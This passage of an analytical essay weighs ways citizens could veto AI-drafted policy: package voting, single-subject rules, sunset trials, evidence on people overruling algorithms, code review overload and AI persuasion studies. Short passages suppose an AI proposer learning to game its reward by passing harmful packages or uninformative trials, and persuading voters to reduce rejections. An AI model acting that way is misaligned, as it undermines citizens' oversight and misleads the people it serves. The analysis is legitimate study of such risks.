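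A second vote on each part would undo the good bargain as well as the bad one. Once A and B are both law, voters 1 and 3 would vote to repeal B because they would be better off without it. Voters 2 and 3 would then vote to repeal A for the same reason. That would restore the original policy, although two of the three voters prefer the package to the original policy. Cooter and Gilbert, in *A Theory of Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule* (2010), conclude from cycles like this that "majority will" has no clear meaning when one proposal covers several issues.

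Cooter and Gilbert also think that most logrolls in citizens' initiatives do harm. In *Some Skepticism About the “Separable Preferences” Approach to the Single Subject Rule* (2010), Hasen and Matsusaka object that nobody has shown harmful packages to be more common than helpful ones. Their example is more lopsided than A and B, with two projects that each bring one voter a gain of 100 and the other two a loss of 1 each. Cooter and Gilbert answer in *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka* (2010) that a good bargain needs faithful agents who can negotiate with one another, whereas the sponsors of an initiative don't represent the public and voters can't negotiate. In *What’s Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (2011), Hasen and Matsusaka still knew of no empirical study showing that initiatives on several subjects had harmed the public. The lack of such a study is weak reassurance, because measuring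 the harm would require knowing what each part was worth to each group.

Cooter and Gilbert's argument seems to me the better guess when the proposer has its own aims, and a weaker one when it tries to serve everyone. An AI system that could predict votes would find packages of both kinds. If its operators rewarded it for getting proposals passed, that reward would not favor A and B over C and D.

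### When one answer depends on another

In the table, voter 1 wants A whether or not B passes. Often, though, a person's view of one question depends on the result of another. *A problem with referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that separate votes on such questions can produce an outcome that every voter likes less than one particular alternative, or one that would lose a head-to-head vote against every alternative.

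Suppose a town is considering a library, a swimming pool and a bus line but can afford only two. Building all three would bankrupt it, which everyone regards as the worst result.

| | Library | Pool | Bus line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each voter votes for the two projects they want, and the town gets all three. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, explain why careful voters can't easily avoid this. The best vote on the bus line depends on whether the library and the pool will pass, so a voter has to guess. That guess should account for the fact that their own vote matters only if the vote on the bus line is close.

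Linked preferences are probably common. *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) shows that voters who care about the total cost will have linked preferences even if the projects have nothing else in common. A person could rank the eight possible outcomes of three yes-or-no questions in 40,320 ways, and only 96 of those rankings have no links between the questions. Real people don't rank outcomes at random, so their preferences are unlinked much more often than that.

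One remedy is to vote on the questions in turn. If the town approves the library and the pool in March, everyone will reject the bus line in June. Lacy and Niou find that sequential voting, like vote-trading, prevents the worst results, and that legislatures are better suited to both than referendums are. A government that put AI drafts to a vote several times a year could hold some votes in sequence by scheduling linked questions on different dates, though whoever chose the order would gain influence over the result.

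Another remedy is to make the questions legally conditional on each other. In September 2022 the Swiss voted on a higher retirement age for women and, separately, on a higher sales tax to support pensions. Neither could take effect unless both passed. Both passed, the higher retirement age with 50.5% of the vote.

### A combination that nobody chose

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) describe a related problem in *The paradox of multiple elections*. When voters decide several questions one by one, the winning combination can be one that no voter, or almost no voter, chose. In the town, nobody voted for all three projects.

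They found that Los Angeles County voters approved 11 of 28 state propositions in November 1990, but none of the roughly 1.8 million people who cast ballots there had chosen the winning side on all 28. Because 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, this is not very surprising. The three environmental bond measures on that ballot are a better test because they allow only eight combinations. Voters approved the first and third and rejected the second, a combination that fewer than 6% of them had chosen. About 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three.

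Whether this matters depends on how the questions are linked. Brams and colleagues prove that, with three questions, item-by-item voting picks the combination that matches the most individual answers across all voters. In the town, three "Yes" results match every voter's answers on two of the three projects. With the same ballots, that outcome could be everybody's second choice and a fair compromise if money were no problem, but it is everybody's last choice if money is short.

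### What counts as one subject

American states have tried to limit packages by law. Marshfield (2026), in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*, counts 24 states where citizens can propose laws or constitutional amendments, and in 18 of them each proposal may cover only one subject. He traces the rule to the nineteenth century, when legislatures spent much of their time on laws that dealt with particular towns and companies or granted individual divorces, and members traded votes to pass them. In 1873 New Jersey passed 1,250 pages of these special laws and about 100 pages of general ones.

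None of these constitutions defines a subject, and a court can fit any two provisions into one subject by describing it broadly enough. In 1998 Florida's supreme court blocked an initiative that would have guaranteed patients a free choice of health care provider. The text barred limits on that choice "by law or contract", and the court held that laws and contracts were two subjects. In 2003 Washington's supreme court allowed a single initiative against certain animal traps and certain poisons, because both concerned ways of killing animals.

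Cooter and Gilbert propose that courts define a subject by asking whether voters' support for one part of a measure depends on whether the other part becomes law. If it does, the parts belong in one question, and if not, the sponsor has to separate them. The test would keep the town's three projects together, so people could vote on a combination. It would split A from B and C from D, which avoids a loss of 4 in one case and forfeits a gain of 2 in the other.

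Judges applying the test would need evidence of voters' preferences, mainly polls. Hasen and Matsusaka expect campaigners to manipulate poll results, for example by advertising that two issues are really one. They add that the test would not make ballots much simpler. It would forbid an easily understood measure that closes schools on Lincoln's birthday and builds a library, but allow a long and confusing measure whose parts depend on one another.

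### Judges who like the policy

*Judges' Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases* (2011) summarises Matsusaka and Hasen's study of how appeal judges apply existing single-subject rules. They collected 765 votes in 154 cases from five states between 1997 and 2006. They classified most initiatives as conservative or liberal and each judge as a Republican or a Democrat, and compared how often judges upheld initiatives that did and did not match their party's views.

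| States | Upheld when the judge's party would favour the policy | Upheld when it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement (Colorado, Florida, Oregon) | 83% | 41% |
| Lenient enforcement (California, Washington) | 88% | 81% |

Party labels are a crude guide to what a judge thinks of a policy, and five states are a small sample. But the 42-point gap in the strict states is large, and it remained after the researchers controlled for the length of the measure, the level of the court and how soon the judge faced election. Gilbert's research found that both law and ideology influence these decisions. Cooter and Gilbert expect their test to leave less room for ideology, but nobody can check this until a state adopts it.

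Marshfield would have courts defer to sponsors on general policy and look harder at provisions that benefit a particular place or company. This would catch some packages like C and D, though a local benefit can also be worth its cost. He relies on voters to judge the rest, since a majority that approves a package must prefer it to the status quo. But a majority can prefer C and D to the status quo too, and that doesn't help voter 3. He also grants that voters judge complex measures well only when rival groups campaign and give them reliable cues. Few of several hundred AI drafts a year would attract such campaigns.

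Switzerland requires unity of subject matter in initiatives that would amend the constitution, and its parliament decides whether an initiative complies. In 1995 it refused to hold a vote on an initiative that would have cut military spending and used part of the money for social security. Parliament has been less strict with its own packages. After voters rejected a corporate tax reform in 2017, it added about two billion francs a year for state pensions, and the new version won 66% of the vote in May 2019. Critics said the combination breached the unity rule. It may have been a fair exchange between people who wanted the tax reform and people who wanted the pension money, but parliament was judging its own package. An AI proposer, or the ministry behind it, should not decide whether its own packages comply with such a rule.

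### Governors who can strike out items

Governors in more than forty American states can veto single items in a spending bill and sign the rest. If packages mostly hide waste, these states should spend less. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin compared state budgets in 1988 and found that the item veto made no significant difference in the long run, though it could affect budgets in the short run under some combinations of party control. Mark Crain and James Miller reported in 1990 that spending grew more slowly where governors could reduce items as well as delete them. States choose whether to give governors these powers, so the differences in spending may reflect the reasons for that choice rather than the powers themselves.

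One might expect small effects when legislators anticipate the veto. If they know the governor will strike out their half of a bargain, they won't vote for the governor's half. The item veto then stops some wasteful bargains and some useful ones, and the total may hardly change.

Striking out parts of a text can also create a policy that nobody proposed. In 2023 Wisconsin's legislature allowed school districts to raise an extra $325 per pupil in 2023–24 and again in 2024–25. Governor Tony Evers deleted some words, two digits and a hyphen, which made the increase recur every year until 2425. The state's supreme court upheld this in 2025. Citizens can do something similar in Italy, where a referendum may repeal part of a law. In April 1993 voters removed a few words from the law on Senate elections, which changed most seats from proportional representation to first-past-the-post. The organisers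 intended that result, but they were in effect writing a new law with a power meant only for repeal.

### Programme, measure or clause

The table compares three units for a citizen veto, for a programme of 20 measures with ten clauses each.

| Unit | Questions | Compromises lost | Hidden provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | 1 | None, unless citizens reject everything | A harmful measure survives if the other 19 outweigh it |
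| Single measure | 20 | Bargains between measures | Only riders inside a measure survive |
| Clause | 200 | Bargains within measures too, and the remaining text may not work | Fewest in principle, but few voters would read 200 clauses |

If attention is limited, the clause has much less of an advantage than the last column suggests. The choice between the first two rows depends mainly on how bad the worst measures are. Suppose a programme has 18 good measures worth 1 each and two harmful ones that each do 3 units of harm, so that it is worth 12 in total. If citizens vote on each measure with the error rates used earlier, catching 70% of harmful measures and wrongly rejecting 30% of good ones, the average result is 10.8. A single vote on the whole programme is better if the programme has more than a 90% chance of passing. If each harmful measure does 10 units of harm, the programme is worth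 −2, while separate votes yield 6.6 on average.

Under a mixed rule, voters could normally decide each measure separately, but the proposer could declare that two or three measures must pass or fail together, as in the Swiss pension votes. Someone independent would have to check that the measures depend on each other or form a worthwhile bargain. Judging the bargain requires an estimate of what each group gains and loses, which an AI system might produce for every package. A published row of +1, +1, −6 would show voters 1 and 2 how much voter 3 would lose, though they could still ignore that loss.

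Citizens could also show how strongly they feel without a package. Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda*, propose giving each voter one ordinary vote per question and a single bonus vote to add wherever they like. Suppose A and B are on the ballot with a third question worth 2 to voter 3 and less to the others. Voter 1 puts the bonus on A, voter 2 on B and voter 3 on the third question. A and B each tie 2–2, and since a veto needs more "No" votes than "Yes" votes, both stand. With C and D instead, voter 3 cares most about stopping one of them and uses the bonus to defeat it 3–2. The other survives, so the loss is 2, compared with 4 for the package and nothing under ordinary separate votes.

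## Adopting first and reviewing later: sunset clauses and trial periods

Citizens voting on a proposal usually have only forecasts to judge it by. A government could instead put the policy into force for a limited time and then ask citizens whether to keep it. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless somebody renews it. A trial period runs a policy for a few months or years, ideally with a plan for measuring its effects.

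Voters will probably judge a policy better after living with it than after only reading about it. But adopting policies before reviewing them exposes voters to harmful ones that an earlier veto might have stopped.

### A vote before and a vote after

Suppose again that 90% of proposals are good, and that a good one yields 1 unit of benefit over its life while a harmful one does 10 units of harm. Suppose also that citizens who vote before adoption reject 30% of good proposals and 70% of harmful ones. The average net benefit per proposal is then 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.33 units.

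Suppose every proposal takes effect at once and citizens vote after a tenth of its useful life. Suppose also that, having seen the results, they reject 10% of good policies and 90% of harmful ones. A good policy then delivers on average 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 of its benefit, and a harmful one does 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of its harm. If 90% of proposals are good, and a harmful policy does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the average result is 0.9 × 0.91 − 0.1 × 0.19 × 10 = 0.63.

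That calculation assumes harm builds up evenly and stops when citizens end the policy. If a harmful policy does all its damage on the first day, the later vote can't prevent any of it.

| Arrangement | Harm stops when the policy ends | Harm is complete and permanent at once |
|---|---|---|
| No citizen vote | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Vote before adoption | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Trial, then a vote | 0.63 | −0.18 |
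| Vote before, trial, then another vote | 0.52 | 0.27 |

If all the harm is permanent, the trial does worse than having no vote at all, because the later vote can only remove good policies by mistake. If part of the harm is permanent and the rest builds up evenly, the trial does better than the earlier vote as long as the permanent part is less than about 37% of the total.

All these error rates are invented, and the trial's advantage depends on the difference between them. If the trial left citizens' error rates unchanged, the result would be 0.29, slightly worse than voting first.

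### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm is the best-known city to have voted on congestion charges after a trial. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014), the city's Social Democratic mayor promised before the 2002 election that there would be no road tolls in the next term. After the election, the Green Party demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, and the Social Democrats agreed. Opponents called for a referendum, which they expected to win, but it took place only after the trial.

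From January to July 2006, drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed a cordon around Stockholm's inner city on a weekday, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the cordon fell by about 22% compared with 2005, and congestion by 30% to 50%. The city then switched the charge off, and in September its residents voted on whether to bring it back.

| Date | Share in favour of the charge |
|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | 43% |
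| Just before the trial | 34% |
| During the trial | 53% |
| Referendum, September 2006 | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charge returned | 65% |
| Late 2013 | 72% |

A vote just before the trial would almost certainly have defeated the charge. Edinburgh voted first, in 2005, and a clear majority rejected its proposed charge, according to *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* by Transport & Environment, a campaign group that favours such charges. The two cities' schemes were not identical, but the contrast is consistent with the Stockholm polls.

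Eliasson thinks some people changed their minds because of what they saw. Many had believed a charge wouldn't work, and the emptier roads proved them wrong. Drivers also found it easier to adapt than they had feared. Surveys and traffic counts together suggest that they were unaware of about three-quarters of the trips they had given up.

He also gives reasons that have little to do with evidence. People became used to paying for road space, and status quo bias favoured the charge once it was in place. Support fell before the trial and rose afterwards in every group, including people without cars. In the group that paid most, support rose from a low of 15% to 53% by 2011. People who never paid may have been responding to the quieter streets, or to newspaper coverage, in which the share of articles with a positive angle rose from 3% to 42%.

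Nobody knows how much of the shift each cause explains. If people come to accept whatever is in force, a trial will reduce wrongful rejections, but it will also make voters more tolerant of harmful policies. In the earlier example, the trial does better than a vote beforehand only if citizens still reject at least 57% of harmful policies at the review.

Living with a policy does not always make people support it, though. Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in 2013, and in September 2014, 57% of voters opposed it, according to the OECD-linked International Transport Forum. The city kept the charge anyway. The revenue was helping to pay for a large infrastructure package, and the national government was matching the money. A later review has little effect if the government has already spent the revenue from the policy.

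Public support after a successful trial is also weak evidence of support for a later, stronger version. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* finds that support fell slightly after the two cities revised their charges. A proposer could trial a mild policy, win the vote and then tighten it, unless citizens' approval covered only the version they had lived with.

Trials also cost money. The International Transport Forum puts the investment in Stockholm's system at €200 million, and the city had to build it before anyone voted.

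### Learning by trying

In *Temporary Legislation*, the American legal scholar Gersen (2007) argues for a presumption in favour of temporary laws when a government responds to a newly recognised risk, because it knows least about the risk when it first acts. He observes that laws which lapse unless renewed take up a significant part of Congress's agenda.

*Learning Through Policy Variation* (Listokin, 2008) treats policymaking as a search, in which uncertainty about a reversible policy can be a reason to try it. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to gain 4 units a year or lose 5 a year, for ten years. It loses half a unit a year on average, so citizens who must accept or refuse it for the whole ten years should refuse. If they can drop it after one bad year, its average value is half of 40 minus half of 5, or 17.5 units. A vote beforehand would block this proposal even if every voter understood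 the odds, so the loss would never appear in a count of wrongful rejections.

Citizens can also learn about the proposer from trials. If an AI system's proposals all ran for a year or two, citizens could see how many turned out well, including those they would have rejected.

A trial is more informative when its results can be compared with something. Stockholm's analysts compared the city with itself a year earlier. That method can detect a sudden 22% fall in traffic but would miss a small change in, say, school results. *Randomizing Law*, by Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, proposes assigning people or firms to different legal rules at random, as medical researchers do with treatments.

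Random trials can also limit permanent harm. Suppose a government tries each policy in a randomly chosen tenth of its towns, then holds a national vote with the same error rates as before. Even if a harmful policy does all its damage at once, it harms only a tenth of the country before the vote. The average result is about 0.55, compared with −0.18 for a national trial and 0.33 for a vote beforehand. This works only if the harm stays in the towns that have the policy, which would be true of a flood defence rule but not of a new pathogen.

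A proposer that faces a vote after a trial may prefer a trial that reveals little. In *Learning Traps* (Sayed, 2025), citizens threaten to remove a leader whose policy turns out badly. The leader experiments boldly when people are nearly sure whether a policy works, but when they are unsure, and a test would be most useful, the leader picks a middling policy whose results teach them nothing. If operators reward an AI system for surviving reviews, it could learn to propose similarly uninformative trials. Someone other than the proposer should choose what the trial measures and how long it lasts.

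### Expiry dates in practice

Laws with an expiry date most resemble a trial, and legislatures, not voters, have decided whether to renew them. In Texas, a state agency closes on a date fixed by law unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another twelve years (Sunset Advisory Commission, *Report to the 89th Legislature*, 2025). The commission's own *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. Of these, 42 ended in abolition and another 54 in a transfer or merger, so about five in six left the agency in place. The commission also claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, and says 80% of its recommendations since 2001 have become law.

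A high rate of renewal could mean that most agencies deserve to exist or that legislators renew them out of habit. Some of the deadlines are not credible, such as the one for the agency that runs Texas's prisons, which the state continued in 2025.

When letting a law or agency expire is unacceptable, anyone who can hold up its renewal gains bargaining power. In 2017 the Texas Senate's presiding officer, Dan Patrick, held back a bill to keep the state medical board and several other agencies open, which forced a special session on property taxes and on his proposal to restrict transgender people's use of public toilets. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests use these "must pass" bills to expand government.

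Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes from a study of American states that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. That is plausible. *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*, published by Quandt's employer, the Cicero Institute, puts the long-run gain from agency sunsets at 27% to 60% of income per head, which is implausibly large. States that adopted them probably grew faster for other reasons.

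Many expiry dates in American tax law were never meant as trials. Senate rules let a simple majority pass a budget bill only if it doesn't add to deficits beyond the period the budget covers, usually ten years. Congress therefore set the income tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 to expire after 2010, extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent. It set the 2017 cuts for individuals to expire at the end of 2025 and made most of those permanent in July 2025.

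Supporters of sunset clauses argue that an expiry date makes legislators confront the full cost of a law each time they renew it. In 2025, however, the Senate's Republican leaders measured costs against a baseline that assumed the expiring tax cuts would continue, so extending them appeared to cost almost nothing. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, had already argued that sunsets rarely give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find her argument compelling for tax but say she applies it too broadly.

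*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* explains why the tax cuts were likely to survive regardless of what they had achieved. Renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that would return if the temporary one lapsed. If the tax cuts had lapsed, taxes would have risen for most households. But even a good temporary policy could lapse if enough people were content with the old one.

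Repeated expiry also discourages investors. Congress let the American tax credit for wind power lapse three times between 1999 and 2004 before renewing it, and each time companies installed at least 70% less new capacity the following year. Some of that drop occurred because companies had rushed to finish projects before the deadline.

### A surveillance power that lapsed

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, and they also pick up many Americans' messages. The law has always had an expiry date. In April 2024, Congress renewed it for two years and tightened the rules for searching Americans' messages, so the deadline did produce some reform.

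The next renewal depended on disputes over other matters. *FISA* (Grayer, 2026) reports that in April 2026 conservative Republicans in the House withheld their votes until the speaker attached an unrelated measure. In June, President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had backed the programme refused to renew it while he remained the pick, and the law lapsed on 12 June (KIOS, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026).

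Legislators also lacked the evidence they needed for a review. In March the court that supervises the programme reportedly found that analysts were using search filters to get round the 2024 rules. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the administration had still not released the ruling in late October, more than six weeks after the legal deadline.

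Collection continued after the law lapsed because existing court orders run until 17 March 2027. Congress had still not renewed the law by 20 November, when *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quoted Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic, as saying he had never felt so close to real reform. Because the lapse had mild consequences, critics had time to hold out for changes.

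Voters can't trade their consent to a renewal as the House members did, but a proposer could attach a rider to a popular policy just before it expired. To prevent this, citizens would need the right to vote on renewing the policy unchanged.

### Which policies to try first

The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* warns that governments often use experiments to launch policies that could not pass as permanent ones, and that supporters organise around them before the evidence arrives. A new benefit soon has recipients and staff who would lose from its repeal. A trial with an end date, like Stockholm's, makes this entrenchment less likely because the policy's supporters have to win a vote to bring it back.

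A later vote also requires the policy's results to appear before the vote. Suppose looser banking rules raise the yearly chance of a crisis to 3%. A two-year trial would pass without a crisis 94% of the time, and citizens would see only cheaper loans. The table sorts some policies by these conditions, assuming a trial of about two years.

| Policy | Would a trial show its effects? | Could the government undo it? | When to vote |
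|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | Yes | Yes, apart from the cost of equipment | After |
| Clinic booking rules | Yes | Yes | After |
| Teaching method | In part | Mostly | After, in towns drawn by lot |
| Looser banking rules | Rarely | Not once a crisis starts | Before |
| Price controls on new power stations | In part | Yes, but investors would have built by then | Before, for a long fixed term |
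| Sale of a national forest | No | No | Before |

Even where a trial suits the policy, people have to live under the policy before they have agreed to it. Eliasson reports that the most frequent objection to the Stockholm trial was its lack of democratic legitimacy, because the mayor had promised not to introduce tolls. Citizens could address this by voting once, in advance, on which kinds of policy a government may try without asking them, and for how long.

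## What happens when people can overrule machine recommendations

Some managers and judges already have a power that resembles a citizen veto. Software recommends whom to hire or whom to hold in jail, and they can reject the recommendation. Researchers can often find out how these decisions turned out, so the decisions are the closest evidence on how well people choose which of an accurate machine's proposals to reject.

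### Hiring managers and bail judges

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that filled simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. Managers saw the rating but could still hire anyone they preferred. The median worker left after 99 days, so the firms mainly wanted people who would stay. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer.

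Managers often overruled the test. It rated applicants green, yellow or red, and Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating while someone with a higher rating went without a job. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions possible with their applicants and vacancies. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Where the researchers could measure output per hour, they found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

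The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because a better-rated applicant turned down the job. But the result held when they kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this was less likely. Managers might also have made exceptions because the better-rated applicants were unusually weak that month. To test this, the researchers looked at yellow and green applicants whom managers passed over for a red one but hired in a later month. These people stayed in the job 12% to 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them.

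*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

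Nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released, just as nobody can see the results of a policy that voters reject. But the city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how often detained defendants would have committed misconduct. Suppose that judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see 14% of those released commit misconduct, and that judges who release 90% see 16%. Since all the judges receive similar defendants, we can extend the trend and estimate that 18% would commit misconduct if a judge released everyone. The researchers repeated this for many cut-off scores and compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge who agreed with the algorithm about who was risky but wanted to release more people would score the same as the algorithm.

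On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

If citizens veto at random, they reject good and harmful proposals equally often, so *s* equals *f* and the earlier formula for the value of a veto becomes the rejection rate multiplied by the average harm per proposal. A random veto therefore improves results only if the average proposal is harmful, in which case the government would do better to stop using the proposer.

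The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so counting overrides would not have shown which judges were better. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that their release rate fell by up to about 12 points after they heard the case of someone arrested for a violent felony while awaiting another trial.

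### When the machine is better than the person

One reason people overrule machines that are better than they are may be that they lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human after seeing both make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey suggested this in 2015, based on experiments in which participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether to stake a bonus on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person.

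In a later paper, the three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A citizen veto allows no adjustment. Voters might resist a proposal less if it left them one small choice, such as the starting date.

People also rely on machines too much. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to see which tendency does more harm. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

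People with an AI's help outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but did 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with the percentage of correct answers on two tasks from a single study.

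| Task | AI alone | People alone | People who saw the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who accepted every answer would have matched the AI, so the difference in the hotel task comes from the answers they rejected. For every 100 reviews, they replaced a correct answer four more times than they corrected a wrong one. In the bird task, they corrected wrong answers 17 more times than they replaced correct ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well also know when to trust themselves.

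The outcome cost of a citizen veto is measured against adopting every proposal automatically, so the shortfall of 0.54 is the relevant figure if the AI judges policy better than citizens do. The gain is the relevant figure for comparing the whole system with government by people alone. Neither number will transfer exactly, because results varied widely between experiments and all the experiments predate the current generation of models. Giving people the AI's explanation or its level of confidence made no significant difference, so this obvious remedy seems unlikely to help.

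### Approval without scrutiny

People can also follow a machine's recommendation for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge whose released defendant commits a crime can presumably point to the recommendation.

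*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

Software companies provide recent evidence on what happens when a machine produces more than people can check. A programmer who wants to change a company's code submits a pull request, which colleagues can approve, question or reject. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company was labelling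 about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The table applies those percentages to the growing number of pull requests.

| What human reviewers did | For every 100 pull requests at the start | For the 310 that replaced them |
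|---|---|---|
| Commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than before, but the number of changes that no person looked at rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers checked many of those changes, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company accepted about the same share of pull requests throughout, and the share that reversed an earlier change did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss outages and defects that appear later. Reviewers may have approved code silently because it was good or because they were busy. The second explanation looks more likely, because the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

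Reviewers who do look at AI-written code seem to take some care over it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds was about the same, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

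These overloaded reviewers mostly approved, whereas voters who face long ballots tend to skip questions or vote "No". Both groups may be giving the easier answer. A reviewer who refuses a change has to explain why and holds up a colleague, while a voter can vote "No" without doing either. If so, the mistakes tired citizens make would depend on the rules of the veto. If every proposal went to a vote, they would reject too many. If a vote required a petition, the easier choice would be not to sign, and harmful proposals would take effect because nobody had read them.

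A government might do what the company did and use AI to check AI, for example by having a second system summarise each proposal for voters, but somebody would still have to check the summaries. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, points out that when an AI summarises thousands of public comments, neither the organisers nor the participants can easily tell whether it has hidden a disagreement.

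### A proposer that argues well

An AI proposer could also reduce rejections by talking to voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes.

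The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had picked the issues, had prepared for about eight hours and could earn performance bonuses. When the debaters were coached by the AI that had beaten them, the gap narrowed only to 4.1 points. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to charity.

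The AI lost its advantage when it had to match debaters' message length and writing speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI wins by supplying more information faster.

Suppose 45% of voters support a proposal and a fifth of all voters discuss it with the proposer's AI. If 48% of the opponents who discuss it switch sides and no supporters do, support rises by about five points to just over 50%, and the proposal passes.

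In the earlier example of voting thresholds, five extra points of support for every proposal would have the same effect as requiring 55% "No" for a veto. Voters would wrongly reject 13% of good proposals instead of 31%, but would reject 45% of harmful ones instead of 69%. The next table shows the value of the veto per proposal when 90% of proposals are good.

| Harm from a bad proposal, relative to the gain from a good one | Without persuasion | With five extra points for "Yes" |
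|---|---|---|
| Equal | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| Ten times | +0.41 | +0.33 |

Persuasion makes voters reject fewer proposals, whether harmful or not. This reduces how much the veto worsens outcomes when the stakes are equal, but makes the veto less useful when harmful proposals do ten times as much damage.

This is a rough upper estimate for a campaign. Participants gave their second rating immediately after the conversation. Opponents of a policy could also use AI, which should cancel some of the effect, and many voters would decline to spend 14 minutes discussing a regulation with the government's chatbot. But a ministry might have a better model than a residents' association, and could offer it to everyone who opened the official voting guide.

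### From one reviewer to millions of voters

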